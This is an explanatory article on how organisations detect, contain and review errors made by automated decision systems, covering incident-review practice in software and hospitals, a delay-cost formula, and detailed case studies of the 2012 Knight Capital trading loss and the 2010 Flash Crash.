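# Investigating and learning from errors made by automated systems that operate at machine speed

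## What errors at machine speed are and how they are investigated

An automated decision system is software that decides or acts without a person approving each case. Trading firms use such systems to place orders, welfare agencies to calculate what people owe or should receive, and car companies to steer vehicles. A newer kind is the AI agent, an AI model that uses software tools to pursue a task over many steps. Organizations usually leave out the human approver so that the software can handle far more cases than staff could. But without an approver, a fault keeps producing wrong decisions until someone notices and steps in. A system runs at machine speed when many errors occur before a person can intervene.

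Hospitals, aviation and computer operations teams have long investigated failures, and most of their methods are designed for failures that happen one at a time. An investigator gathers the records, talks to the people who were there, works out what went wrong and proposes changes. One fault in an automated system can produce thousands of errors within an hour, or a few errors a day for years, and it is not yet clear how much of the older practice applies to such errors.

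### Adverse events, near misses and incidents

An adverse event is one in which a system's operation harmed, or may have harmed, someone or something. A near miss is an error that could have caused harm but did not. If a welfare agency's software sends a man a demand for money he does not owe, that is an adverse event. If a clerk withdraws the letter before it goes out, that is a near miss.

Institutions define these terms differently. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, applies "adverse" to any event with a negative consequence, including power failures and natural disasters. It reserves "incident" for the smaller set of occurrences that endanger information systems or break security rules. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*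 (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions used for AI. Those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the European Union's AI Act rest mainly on harm that has already happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also includes events that nearly caused harm. An organisation that records only harm loses the evidence from near misses, which can expose the same faults as accidents without hurting anyone. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

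They also leave open whether a failure that recurs is one incident or many. *Being On-Call*, Google's guide to how its engineers take turns answering alarms, defines an incident as a sequence of events and alerts that share a root cause and would belong in the same written review. By that definition, ten thousand wrong letters from one faulty line of code are a single incident. This is useful for the engineer who has to fix the line, but much less useful for the ten thousand recipients, who each have a separate loss. It therefore helps to distinguish an error, which is a single wrong decision or action, from an incident, which is the whole episode that a fault produces.

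### Fast, numerous and silent errors

In some errors, the system acts many times a second and does the damage before anyone can react, as happened when Knight Capital's faulty trading software flooded the US stock market with orders in 2012. This speed makes the job harder for whoever has to stop the system.

Other errors are numerous but not especially fast. The same fault affects many people, and each decision looks ordinary on its own. This happened under Robodebt, the Australian government's automated scheme for raising welfare debts. In such cases, most of the work comes after the system has stopped, when someone has to find the people affected and establish what happened to each of them.

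Errors can also go unnoticed for months. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the companies that build and run AI systems may be unable to detect diffuse harms and depend on the people affected to report them. They cite a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. That figure probably understates the difficulty, because it covers only incidents that somebody caught, and customers of a cloud service have a good idea of what a working service looks like. A person who receives a wrong benefit calculation may be unable to tell that it is wrong.

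A single case can have all of these properties. Suppose an agency's software recalculates its entire caseload overnight and underpays fifty thousand people by a small amount. The software makes the errors in an hour, they affect a whole population, and if the sums are small enough, nobody complains until the following year.

### The stages from error to lesson

Detection occurs when a person notices that something is wrong or a monitoring system flags it. Nelson and colleagues observe that computer networks generally produce so many suspicious events that organisations need software to filter them down to a number people can read. Staff then triage the alerts by urgency, and Nelson and colleagues warn against handling them first come, first served. More sensitive monitors catch more faults but also raise more false alarms. Google warns that engineers who receive trivial alerts every hour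 start to give serious ones less attention than they need.

Containment means stopping an error from doing further harm, whether or not anyone knows its cause. Software engineers normally contain an error before explaining it. Increment's *What happens when the pager goes off?* describes engineers reducing the effect on customers "without root-causing", and only then looking for the fault. In an example from Google's *Postmortem Culture*, an engineer released a change that had been thoroughly tested but took down a critical service through an unexpected interaction. He could reverse the change immediately because he didn't need to understand the interaction first, and the outage lasted four minutes. However, containing an error can conflict with explaining it. Nelson and colleagues point out that a security team may learn more by watching an intruder for a while, but that this delays the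 return to normal operation.

Reconstruction means establishing from records what a system did and in what order. It depends on logs that somebody decided to keep before the incident. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish technical records, such as users' interactions with the system and changes to its permissions, from organisational ones, such as who approved a change and which safeguards were supposed to be in place. Root-cause analysis then traces the incident to the technical and organisational conditions that produced it.

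Disclosure means telling people outside the team about an error, including customers, regulators and sometimes the public. Correction means finding the people affected, telling them and repairing the harm. Prevention means making changes so that a repeat is less likely or less damaging.

These stages overlap in practice. According to Nelson and colleagues, teams should often share lessons as soon as they find them, rather than wait for recovery to finish. Under NHS England's *Guide to responding proportionately to patient safety incidents* (2025), hospital staff remove faulty equipment as soon as practicable, while the study of underlying conditions proceeds at its own pace.

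Procedures for investigating errors don't always include correcting the harm to the people affected. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Incident Review and Postmortem Best Practices* draws on answers from more than 50 software teams. The usual procedure it summarizes runs from detection to a list of improvements for the engineers to make, with no step for finding customers who lost something and making it up to them. That omission is understandable for an outage, because much of the harm ends when the service comes back, but a wrong decision about a person stays wrong after the software is fixed. In medicine, NHS England separates the duty to the patient from the decision to investigate. If an incident caused moderate or greater harm, hospitals must meet their duty of candour, an obligation to be open with the patient, even if they see nothing new to learn and choose not to investigate.

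### How a post-incident review works

A post-incident review is an organised study of an incident after it has been contained, to explain it and prevent a repeat. Software companies often call the document a postmortem. Google's postmortems record the incident, its impact, what people did to resolve it, its causes and the follow-up actions. Google advises teams to decide in advance what triggers a postmortem. Common triggers are a visible outage beyond a certain length, any loss of data, an intervention by the engineer on duty, and a failure of monitoring, which usually means a person had to discover the problem.

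Investigators start with a timeline. NHS England provides a template for one, which investigators update as information comes in, using the gaps to decide what to ask about. Interviews fill some of those gaps. O'Reilly's *Broken Incentives and Initiatives*, a chapter from a handbook on such reviews, recommends asking "What was your thought process when you took that action?" instead of just "why", which people tend to hear as an accusation. Hospital investigators also watch the ordinary work being reviewed, since what staff do on a normal day often differs from the written procedure and from their own account of it.

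The investigators then look for contributing factors, as practice has shifted away from seeking a single cause. In the Five Whys, a popular technique, the group asks "why?" of each answer until it reaches something fundamental. Andrew Hatch of LinkedIn, quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer, objects that this method focuses on one cause and leaves others unexamined. NHS England has moved away from root cause analysis for a similar reason. The technique was meant for examining whole systems, but in practice it encouraged simple chains of cause and effect. O'Reilly sees little or no value in isolating a single cause.

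That last position is hard to accept in full for automated systems. When a program miscalculates debts, a particular rule is at fault, and engineers have to find that rule before they can safely switch the program back on. But the rule does not explain why testers passed it, why no monitor caught it or why complaints had no effect, and searching for several factors is plainly better for answering those questions. The term root-cause analysis can cover both kinds of inquiry as long as investigators don't stop at the faulty rule.

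A wider group usually discusses the findings, and each agreed action goes onto the work list of the team that owns that part of the system. John Allspaw, a former chief technology officer of Etsy who now advises companies on incidents, told The Pragmatic Engineer that this last step often leaves little time for the rest. He said companies spend an hour at most on several incidents, list tasks and assume they have learned something. He thinks most reports are "written to be filed, not to be read or learned from". The software firm Honeycomb stopped tracking such tasks after noticing that its engineers would have done most of them anyway. However, it had about 35 engineers and could rely on informal memory, which a government department could not do.

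### Why many reviews are blameless

In a blameless review, investigators look for causes without accusing any person or team. In Google's version, they assume that everyone meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. They avoid blame because people who expect punishment will hide problems, and the organisation then loses its main source of knowledge about its own faults.

Evidence from medicine supports the first half of this. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From* (Louch, Macrae and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of the English National Health Service (NHS) and found that fear of blame was a recurrent reason for not reporting. Staff also lacked time, and many heard nothing back when they did report. In one of the studies, only 28% of staff who had filed a report received feedback on the action taken, and 60% saw similar incidents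 happen again. A hospital could therefore abolish blame and still collect few reports if nobody answered them. The evidence that blameless reviews reduce failures is weaker. Google credits them with fewer outages, but it is judging its own practice and gives no comparative figures.

The Pragmatic Engineer answers the usual objection to blameless reviews, that they leave nobody accountable, by distinguishing responsibility for a repair from fault for the breakage. In the same article, Chris Evans, a founder of the software company incident.io, describes how these reviews can go wrong when managers demand that an outage never happen again, because teams then use the reviews' polite language to shift blame to one another. NHS England handles discipline and negligence claims separately from its learning process, so somebody may still have to answer for what happened.

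When an automated system makes an error, there may have been no operator at the controls. The relevant human choices were made earlier, in design, testing and approval, sometimes years before and at another company. The reviewer has to interview the people who made them, and the reasons for shielding a nurse or a junior engineer do not necessarily apply to an executive who ignored warnings.

### What the review assumes about time and numbers

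A careful review is slow. Google estimates that an incident takes six hours of work on average, including analysis, repair, the written review and bug fixes. It concludes that an engineer can handle at most two incidents in a 12-hour shift, and it aims for none on a typical day. The Pragmatic Engineer found that many companies aim to finish their analysis within 36 to 48 hours. In English hospitals, where investigators have to consult patients and families as well as staff, NHS England expects most responses to take one to three months and none to take more than six.

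These schedules work only if incidents are scarce. Nelson and colleagues write that when the previous edition of their guide appeared in 2012, security incidents were relatively rare and narrow in scope, and teams usually finished with one in a day or two. They report that incidents are now frequent and that recovery often takes weeks or months. Incidents had therefore stopped being scarce in computer security before AI agents came into wide use.

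Organisations limit this work in two ways. One is to group errors by cause, as Google does, so that a thousand alerts with the same cause need only one review. The other is to choose which incidents to investigate. NHS England's *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework* dropped the category of "Serious Incidents", which had a fixed threshold, and lets hospitals weigh the effort of investigating against the effort of improving care. If a type of incident is already well understood and improvements are under way, staff may record it and attend to the people affected without investigating it. The change responded to years of complaints, recounted by Louch and colleagues, that health services "collect too much and do too little".

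Both methods save time on learning. Neither reduces the number of people to whom the organisation owes a correction.

### The arithmetic of delay

A simple formula relates the pace of a faulty system to the pace of the people responding to it:

errors before containment = error rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop)

A hypothetical system makes 100 wrong decisions a minute. Its operators need 10 minutes to detect the fault, 20 to decide what to do and 5 to stop it. The system makes 3,500 errors in those 35 minutes.

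| Change in the response | Total delay | Errors | Errors saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 minutes | 3,500 | – |
| Halve the time to detect | 30 minutes | 3,000 | 500 |
| Halve the time to decide | 25 minutes | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| Halve the time to stop | 32.5 minutes | 3,250 | 250 |

Each minute saved at any stage prevents 100 errors, so shortening the longest delay can prevent the most errors. In this example, the longest delay is the time managers spend conferring. Even with instant detection, the organisation would still make 2,500 errors during that time. Ordinary response targets also allow many errors at this rate. Google typically expects an engineer to be working on an urgent alarm within 5 minutes and on a less pressing one within 30, long enough for 500 and 3,000 errors respectively.

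The proportions reverse for a slow, silent fault. A system that makes ten wrong decisions a day for a year before anyone notices produces 3,650 errors, slightly more than the fast one. Almost all of them occur before the fault is detected. If deciding and stopping took the same 25 minutes as before, the system would make less than one further error on average.

The formula assumes that the error rate is constant, that all errors are equally bad, and that harm stops when the system stops. But a trading loss can keep growing after the last order, and a family that goes without a benefit payment may fall behind on its rent.

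Review time also grows with the number of errors. If a person needs 30 minutes to examine each of the 3,500 decisions, the job takes 1,750 hours, or about 44 working weeks for one employee. To explain the fault, investigators can treat the episode as one incident, which takes six hours on average at Google. Giving each error a review of that length would take 21,000 hours. But to work out what each person should get back, staff or software may have to check all 3,500 decisions.

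### The claim that response must match the machine

Figures like these underlie the common claim that response and review must match the machine's speed and volume. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) made an early version of this claim in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He argued that machines can finish a task long before people understand how they performed it, so human criticism arrives too late to matter. To avoid disaster, he argued, people's understanding should in general develop "pari passu", at an equal pace, with the machine's performance.

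Put this broadly, the claim covers at least four kinds of work, which may need different speeds.

Containment would require cutting the 35 minutes in the example towards zero. People cannot confer in seconds, which suggests automatic cut-offs or rules that let a junior employee stop the system without asking permission. The drawback is false alarms, since halting a payment system or a hospital's software also does harm.

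Record-keeping would have to run as fast as the system and capture every action. Sidhu and colleagues warn that detailed logs of user activity intrude on privacy, and that AI agents' memory systems may not preserve enough for an investigator to trace what happened.

To explain errors as fast as a machine makes them, investigators would have to reach a finding within minutes, or a separate finding for each of thousands of errors. Working that fast can lead to mistakes. Google notes that an engineer under stress who sees the same alarm for the fourth time in a week is tempted to assume it has the same cause as the previous three. But delay is also a problem because, as NHS England notes, nobody may act on what investigators have found until they report.

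When an agency corrects errors, the number of cases is a bigger problem than speed, although a month's wait for a refund matters a great deal to someone who cannot pay the rent. The agency could save the 1,750 hours by recalculating every case in bulk, but a mistake in the new calculation would affect the same people again.

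## Knight Capital, 2012: stopping a faulty trading system

For 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital Americas placed stock market orders that no customer had requested. Knight, which accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the episode in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight accepted the settlement without admitting or denying the findings.

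### How 212 orders became four million

The fault was in SMARS, Knight's order router, a program that decides where to send an order and in what portions. If a customer wants 1,000 shares and the router finds 400 on one exchange and 600 on another, it splits the customer's order, known as the parent, into two child orders and sends one to each exchange. Some part of the software also has to count the shares as they arrive, so that the router stops once the customer has all 1,000.

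SMARS contained an old function, Power Peg, which had a counter of this kind. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where an order could still activate it. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code, which disconnected it from Power Peg, and did not retest the old function. Power Peg could still send child orders but could no longer stop when the parent order was full.

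In July 2012, Knight was preparing for the Retail Liquidity Program, a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders that would open on 1 August. Knight's programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg. Orders for the scheme would carry a flag, a yes-or-no marker that determines which code the router runs. The programmers reused Power Peg's old flag, which was safe only if Knight removed the old code from every server.

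SMARS ran on eight servers. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few of them at a time, and a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. Installing the code in stages gave little protection. Staging normally lets a fault show up on a few machines first, but the scheme that would use the flag had not opened yet.

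When the market opened, seven servers handled the orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg. The server sent out child orders, the exchanges filled them, and the server kept sending more because nothing was counting the filled shares. Another part of Knight's software recorded that the customers' orders had been filled, but it did not pass this information to SMARS.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders, known as parent orders, led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. That is roughly 18,900 trades for each customer order, or 1,480 a second. The SEC's press release (2013) describes the 4 million as orders sent, while the settlement counts them as completed trades. The number of orders and the number of trades can differ because one order can result in several trades, but either description gives a rate of at least 1,480 a second.

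The loss works out at a little over $10 million a minute. This is only an average, because Knight lost the money on the shares it was left holding or owing. By the end it had bought about $3.5 billion of stock in 80 companies and sold short about $3.15 billion in 74 others. Its trading also moved prices, so some other traders overpaid and others got a bargain. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading volume.

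### Warnings before the market opened

Knight's systems had produced evidence of the fault before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. Some customers had sent orders for pre-market trading, and SMARS processed these too. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff automated emails that referred to SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 of them by the opening.

Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Staff had nearly an hour and a half to act before the market opened, about twice as long as the incident lasted. They did not use the emails to diagnose the problem after the opening either. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the incident by feeding these messages into its monitoring. That is probably right, although the settlement does not give the number of similar emails staff received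 on an ordinary morning. If there were usually dozens, another 97 would have been easy to overlook.

Soon after the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in the 33 Account, where Knight temporarily held trades that its systems could not match to a customer's order. The account mixed positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where this one was coming from.

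The monitoring tool made this harder. It relied on people to watch it and sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure. It did not display the limits for each account, so viewers had to memorize them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, and its reports that morning were inaccurate.

Detection therefore took little of the 45 minutes. Most of the delay counted in the formula for errors before containment came from deciding what to do and stopping the system.

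### Repairing a system while it runs

Knight had no procedures to guide its staff through a serious incident. It relied mainly on its technology team, who looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading.

In one attempted repair, Knight's team made matters worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Reversing the latest change is usually a sensible first move, as it was in Google's four-minute outage. At Knight, it restored Power Peg on those servers while customers' orders were still arriving with the flag that activated it, so more parent orders set off the same runaway process. Reversing a change is safe only if the old software can handle the orders now arriving, and Knight's team could not have known whether it could because they were still trying to diagnose the fault.

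Knight's technical staff could have disconnected SMARS without diagnosing the fault. The SEC found that they needed clear guidance on "when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market". Without it, they would have had to decide on their own authority to shut down a system that carried about 1% or more of all trading in US-listed shares, interrupting service to customers whose orders were going through normally. The settlement does not record whether anyone proposed disconnecting it.

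### What a pre-set limit would have done

Knight's 33 Account was supposed to hold no more than $2 million in total positions. Enforcing that limit could have stopped the trading, but Knight had not connected the limit to any control that could block orders. The firm's unwanted positions eventually came to about $6.65 billion, more than 3,300 times the limit.

We can roughly estimate how much an automatic cut-off could have saved by assuming that the $6.65 billion position built up evenly over the 45 minutes and that the loss stayed proportional to the position's size.

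| Automatic limit on positions | Time until cut-off | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | under 1 second | $140,000 |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| $1 billion | 6 minutes 46 seconds | $69 million |
| None | 45 minutes | $460 million |

The positions probably did not build up evenly, since the failed repair brought in more servers partway through. A slower start would have delayed the cut-off, but the loss at that point would have been much the same because it depends on the size of the position. The calculation also leaves out orders already on their way to the exchanges. Even so, a limit fifty times the $2 million Knight had written down would have avoided about 98% of the loss. Knight might well have needed a limit higher than $2 million, because the account collected unmatched trades from across the firm.

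A more precise control would have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The SEC listed this among the controls Knight lacked. If a customer wants 1,000 shares and the router has already bought 1,000, the next child order must be wrong, whatever the cause. This check could have stopped the excess trading on each of the 212 orders almost as soon as it began.

Knight had a price control that kept orders within 9.5% of the best price available in the market. It did not apply to orders that arrived before the opening and were meant for the opening auction, and all 212 orders were of that type. Knight also knew how to build an automatic shutdown, since one of its trading groups had strategies that stopped by themselves when their profits or losses passed a limit.

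### The narrow response to an earlier loss

Knight had lost money to a similar error ten months earlier. One weekend in October 2011, it used test data to rehearse recovering from a disaster. On Monday morning, a trading desk mistakenly kept using the test data to generate automated price quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million.

Knight then restricted that system to market hours, changed it to stop quoting after a trade, and added a check of the test data to its disaster-recovery list. These were reasonable repairs to the system that had failed. But according to the SEC, Knight limited itself to changes "designed to prevent the exact problem at hand from recurring" and did not consider whether it could stop erroneous orders regardless of which system sent them or why.

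Knight's routine compliance reviews had a similar gap. Staff listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. That question is easier to recognize as important after a router has failed, and a large broker has many components that could fail. But Knight could have limited the whole firm's positions without predicting which component would fail.

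Knight had from October to August to learn from the first loss, so a faster review would have made little difference. The SEC criticized the review for being too narrow. In this case, people had to match the machine's pace to contain the failure, but not to carry out the investigation that should have come before it.

### The market access rule

The SEC brought its case under the market access rule, which it had adopted in November 2010 and which applied to Knight from July 2011. The rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or a similar venue, or that let customers do so through them. Its text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires controls "reasonably designed" to do several things:

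- reject orders that would take a customer or the broker itself past a pre-set credit or capital threshold;
- reject orders whose price or size looks wrong, either singly or over a short period, and orders that appear to be duplicates;
- give surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades.

The broker must keep its financial controls under its direct and exclusive control. It must review their effectiveness at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, five months before the incident, but it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, a drafting error that he did not notice.

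The rule requires the broker to block bad orders before they reach the market, and only software can do that at 1,480 trades a second. The rule does not mention a switch for shutting down a whole system, but the SEC faulted Knight for having no procedure to halt SMARS when it malfunctioned. The law firm WilmerHale advised other brokers to study the settlement because the SEC had issued no formal guidance on the rule and the case showed how broadly the agency would interpret it.

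This was the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule. Knight agreed to pay $12 million, under 3% of what it had lost, and to hire an independent consultant to examine its controls. The terms the SEC announced included no payment to traders who had bought or sold at distorted prices.

### Limits and kill switches since Knight

European law now explicitly requires a kill switch. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a firm that trades by algorithm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. It must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order, which Knight's staff could not do quickly for the positions in the 33 Account. Before using an algorithm, the firm must set limits on the price, value and number of its orders and on the size of its positions.

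Cancelling unexecuted orders would not have been enough at Knight, because the exchanges had already completed millions of trades and SMARS would have kept sending new orders to replace the cancelled ones. Someone also had to stop the router. The regulation separately requires firms to make sure they can switch an algorithm off when market conditions make it necessary.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) gives more detailed guidance in its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). The briefing distinguishes hard blocks, which traders cannot override, from soft blocks, which warn a trader that an order is approaching a limit and let the trader decide. Firms must have hard blocks, and ESMA strongly recommends soft ones. ESMA also expects firms to add up the child orders that an algorithm sends and check the total against the parent order,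 to avoid "possible loops of the executing algorithm" like the one at Knight.

Firms seem to have adopted most of this. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money and found adequate pre-trade controls at all of them. At many, an order that breached a control could not leave the firm's internal gateway. However, the sample was small, and the regulator relied largely on the firms' self-assessments, supporting documents and meetings. It also found that some firms had not clearly recorded who was responsible for their controls, and some had out-of-date or unclear procedures for testing and installing algorithms.

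The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, reports similar problems. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) lists failings that its staff still find under the market access rule. Some firms set limits that make no sense for their business. Others lack adequate procedures for raising a limit during the day, including for approving the change and restoring the old limit afterwards. Some exclude certain types of order from their price controls, as Knight did with orders for the opening auction. FINRA does not give the number of firms involved, so it is unclear how common these failings are. They show that an automatic limit still depends on the people who set it, and FINRA recommends that firms regularly test whether their hard blocks work.

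### When stopping does harm

An automatic halt can also cause harm. A broker that disconnects from the market leaves its customers' orders unfilled, and a customer trying to sell while prices fall may lose money with every minute of delay. A firm that has bought one share and is about to sell another to offset the risk may be left with only half of the trade. The FCA describes algorithmic firms as a major source of liquidity, meaning that other traders rely on them to be ready to buy and sell. If a large one suddenly withdraws, prices may swing more sharply.

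Regulators have responded by asking for halts that a firm can apply in part. According to ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer to a question about the European rule, a single decision must be enough to withdraw all of a firm's orders or any subset of them. But it suggests that firms with one central switch use "adequate and gradual procedures" to limit the risk of disorder. Knight could have disconnected SMARS and kept its other systems trading. (Exchanges can also pause trading for everyone, which is a separate measure.)

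The objection is weak against the narrowest controls. Once a customer's order was filled, further child orders served nobody, so a check that blocked them would not have harmed the customer. The objection is stronger against limits on size or price, because a large but genuine order on a turbulent day can look like a mistake. A soft block suits that case, provided that the software holds the order until someone has reviewed it. If Knight's software had raised a warning but kept trading while staff considered it, the firm would have lost about $10 million a minute.

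## The Flash Crash, 2010: reconstructing a market collapse

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices fell by 5 to 6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Some shares briefly sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The Flash Crash, as this episode became known, came from many firms' programs reacting to one another, so no firm could have explained it from its own records. Most of the programs seem to have done what their owners intended, whereas Knight's losses two years later came from a fault in one firm's software.

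The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures trading, investigated the crash with the SEC. Their staffs published a joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, almost five months after the crash. Its executive summary, reproduced in the Can Turtles Fly blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010), describes two crises, the first in futures and the second in individual shares.

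### A sale with no limit on price

Investors were already worried about European government debt, and by 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones Industrial Average was down about 2.5%. At 2:32, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to offset some of its losses if the shares it owned fell in price. The E-Mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The regulators did not name the company, but press reports widely identified it as Waddell & Reed of Kansas, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

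The company's software aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts that the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. In an earlier sale of similar size, the company had traded partly by hand and used programs that took price and time into account. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell in that earlier sale, compared with 20 minutes this time.

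Volume was a poor guide because it rises when traders resell the same contracts to one another. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the software aims to sell 900 in the next. If traders then resell contracts to one another until volume reaches 30,000 a minute, the software aims to sell 2,700, even though no one new wants to own them.

Something like this happened on 6 May. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold much for long, probably bought many of the first contracts. They accumulated about 3,300 and then began to sell. In 14 seconds just after 2:45, they traded over 27,000 contracts among themselves and with others, but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with.

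Meanwhile, waiting orders to buy fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to under 50,000 by mid-afternoon, 15,000 at 2:40 and about 1,000 some four minutes later. Berman (2010) gave these figures in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, a speech about the investigation he worked on at the SEC. The E-Mini's price fell by more than 5% in the last four and a half minutes of the decline.

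### The five-second pause

At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software automatically paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. During a pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange does not complete any trades (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). The pause is meant to interrupt a chain of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once the price drops to a chosen level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next.

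Such a chain had begun. CME Group, the exchange's owner, reported in a letter to the SEC that the E-Mini fell 12.75 points in about half a second, on sales of only 1,100 contracts. It fell the last 6 points in 5 milliseconds, as the exchange carried out stop orders for about 400 contracts. When trading resumed, the price was 1,056.75. It rose by more than 40 points in the next three minutes, according to CME's testimony to the Senate (Duffy, 2010).

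The timing is good evidence that the pause helped. So is the fact that the mutual fund company's software had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and kept selling until 2:51 while prices rose. The fall ended while the original seller was still in the market, which suggests that the pause gave buyers time to come back. But a pause triggered by an extreme fall will often come near the bottom anyway, and there is no way to know what would have happened without it. CME also had a commercial interest in crediting its own safeguard.

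The pause's exact effect is uncertain, but it came before anyone had diagnosed the problem, unlike the attempted repair at Knight. Investigators spent the summer working out why the market had needed the pause.

The pause covered only the E-Mini, however. At about 2:45, large price moves triggered automatic pauses in the trading programs of many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares. Their staff then had to decide whether the prices were real or the result of bad data, and whether it was safe to continue. Some firms returned to trading by hand but could follow only a few shares, and many others withdrew entirely.

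Pausing was a sensible way for each firm to limit the damage, but together the pauses left sellers across the market without buyers. Some orders to sell at any available price reached stub quotes, placeholder prices as low as a penny that firms post to meet a duty to quote at all times. Procter & Gamble was down 23% at one point and 36% a minute later. Berman was surprised that the entire market lacked buyers for about $25 million of its shares at the 23% discount. He compared the firms' uncoordinated pauses to a stadium in which half the crowd stands and the other half sits.

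Most prices had returned to normal by about 3:00, 28 minutes after the sale began. Over 98% of the shares traded in the previous 20 minutes had sold at prices within 10% of their 2:40 price.

### Five months to explain half an hour

The agencies released preliminary findings 12 days after the crash and their final report on 1 October, 148 days after it (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010, *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*). Investigators knew about the sale of 75,000 contracts from the start, but they could not yet say whether it mattered, because the company had sold half the contracts while the price was recovering.

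Investigators also suspected other causes. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in many shares that afternoon, and other exchanges had stopped sending orders to its sister exchange, Arca. Over the summer, many people blamed delays in the public price feeds.

To choose between these explanations, investigators had to establish whether the trouble began in futures or in shares. The CFTC assembled the E-Mini records in a few weeks because only one exchange traded the contract. Shares traded on many exchanges, each with its own formats, conventions and databases. A dedicated SEC team began collecting the share records in June and did not have them in one database until mid-August. In a later account quoted in FinTech Futures' *Market surveillance*, Berman said the team had to use "billions of individual records" to reconstruct the order books (the lists of waiting orders to buy and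 sell) of thousands of stocks. He said in that account that the work took nearly four months, but in his speech he had said three.

Differences between clocks limited what the team could learn from these records. If exchange A's clock runs 20 milliseconds ahead of exchange B's, a trade on A made 10 milliseconds before one on B will carry the later time. An investigator could then mistake the effect for the cause. People at the exchanges and trading firms warned the SEC that the many lags and uncertainties made it impossible to reconstruct trading to the millisecond. The team mostly added up its data minute by minute instead. This was enough to show that buyers left the futures market before the share market, though it could hide events as brief as the 5-millisecond drop in the E-Mini.

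While one team collected data, teams of 20 or more interviewed trading firms for hours at a time, up to four firms a day. The interviewers expected to hear about the New York exchange's slowdowns and the problems with Arca, but the firms that had withdrawn said these had generally not stopped them from trading. They had withdrawn because they had hit their risk limits or did not trust the prices on their screens. Investigators could see from order records that a firm had withdrawn, but they had to ask people why. If the agencies had published a definite conclusion in May, they might well have blamed the exchanges' procedures.

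### The dispute over the cause

The agencies' staffs concluded that a large automated sale could cause extreme price movements in a stressed market, especially if the software ignored price. CME Group (2010) defended the seller the day the report came out. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's trading in the E-Mini, and that the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes. The seller had sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising.

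These figures are compatible with the official account. Much of the trading consisted of firms passing contracts to one another, so a seller's share of total volume is a poor measure of the pressure it put on prices. A more useful comparison covers only investors who meant to keep what they bought or not buy back what they sold. Between 2:32 and 2:45, according to the joint report, the sellers in this group sold over 80,000 contracts net, while the buyers bought about 50,000. The mutual fund company sold about 35,000 of the 80,000. Without it, the remaining sellers would have sold roughly 45,000, fewer than the buyers bought.

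That calculation assumes everyone else would have behaved the same way, which they probably would not have. CME was also right that the market was weak before the sale began. By 2:30, the value of waiting orders to buy the E-Mini had fallen 55%. The sale does much to explain why the collapse began when it did, but the same sale on a calm day might have done little damage.

Berman described a second-by-second CFTC analysis of the E-Mini, which found that the sell order affected prices mainly by changing how other traders behaved over several minutes. The SEC's data on shares showed a similar pattern. Seventeen high-frequency firms handled 40 to 50% of trading by value that day, about their usual proportion, and took as much liquidity from the market as they supplied. Berman concluded that these firms had followed the selling rather than started it. They also did not steady prices, which some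 of their defenders had claimed they would do.

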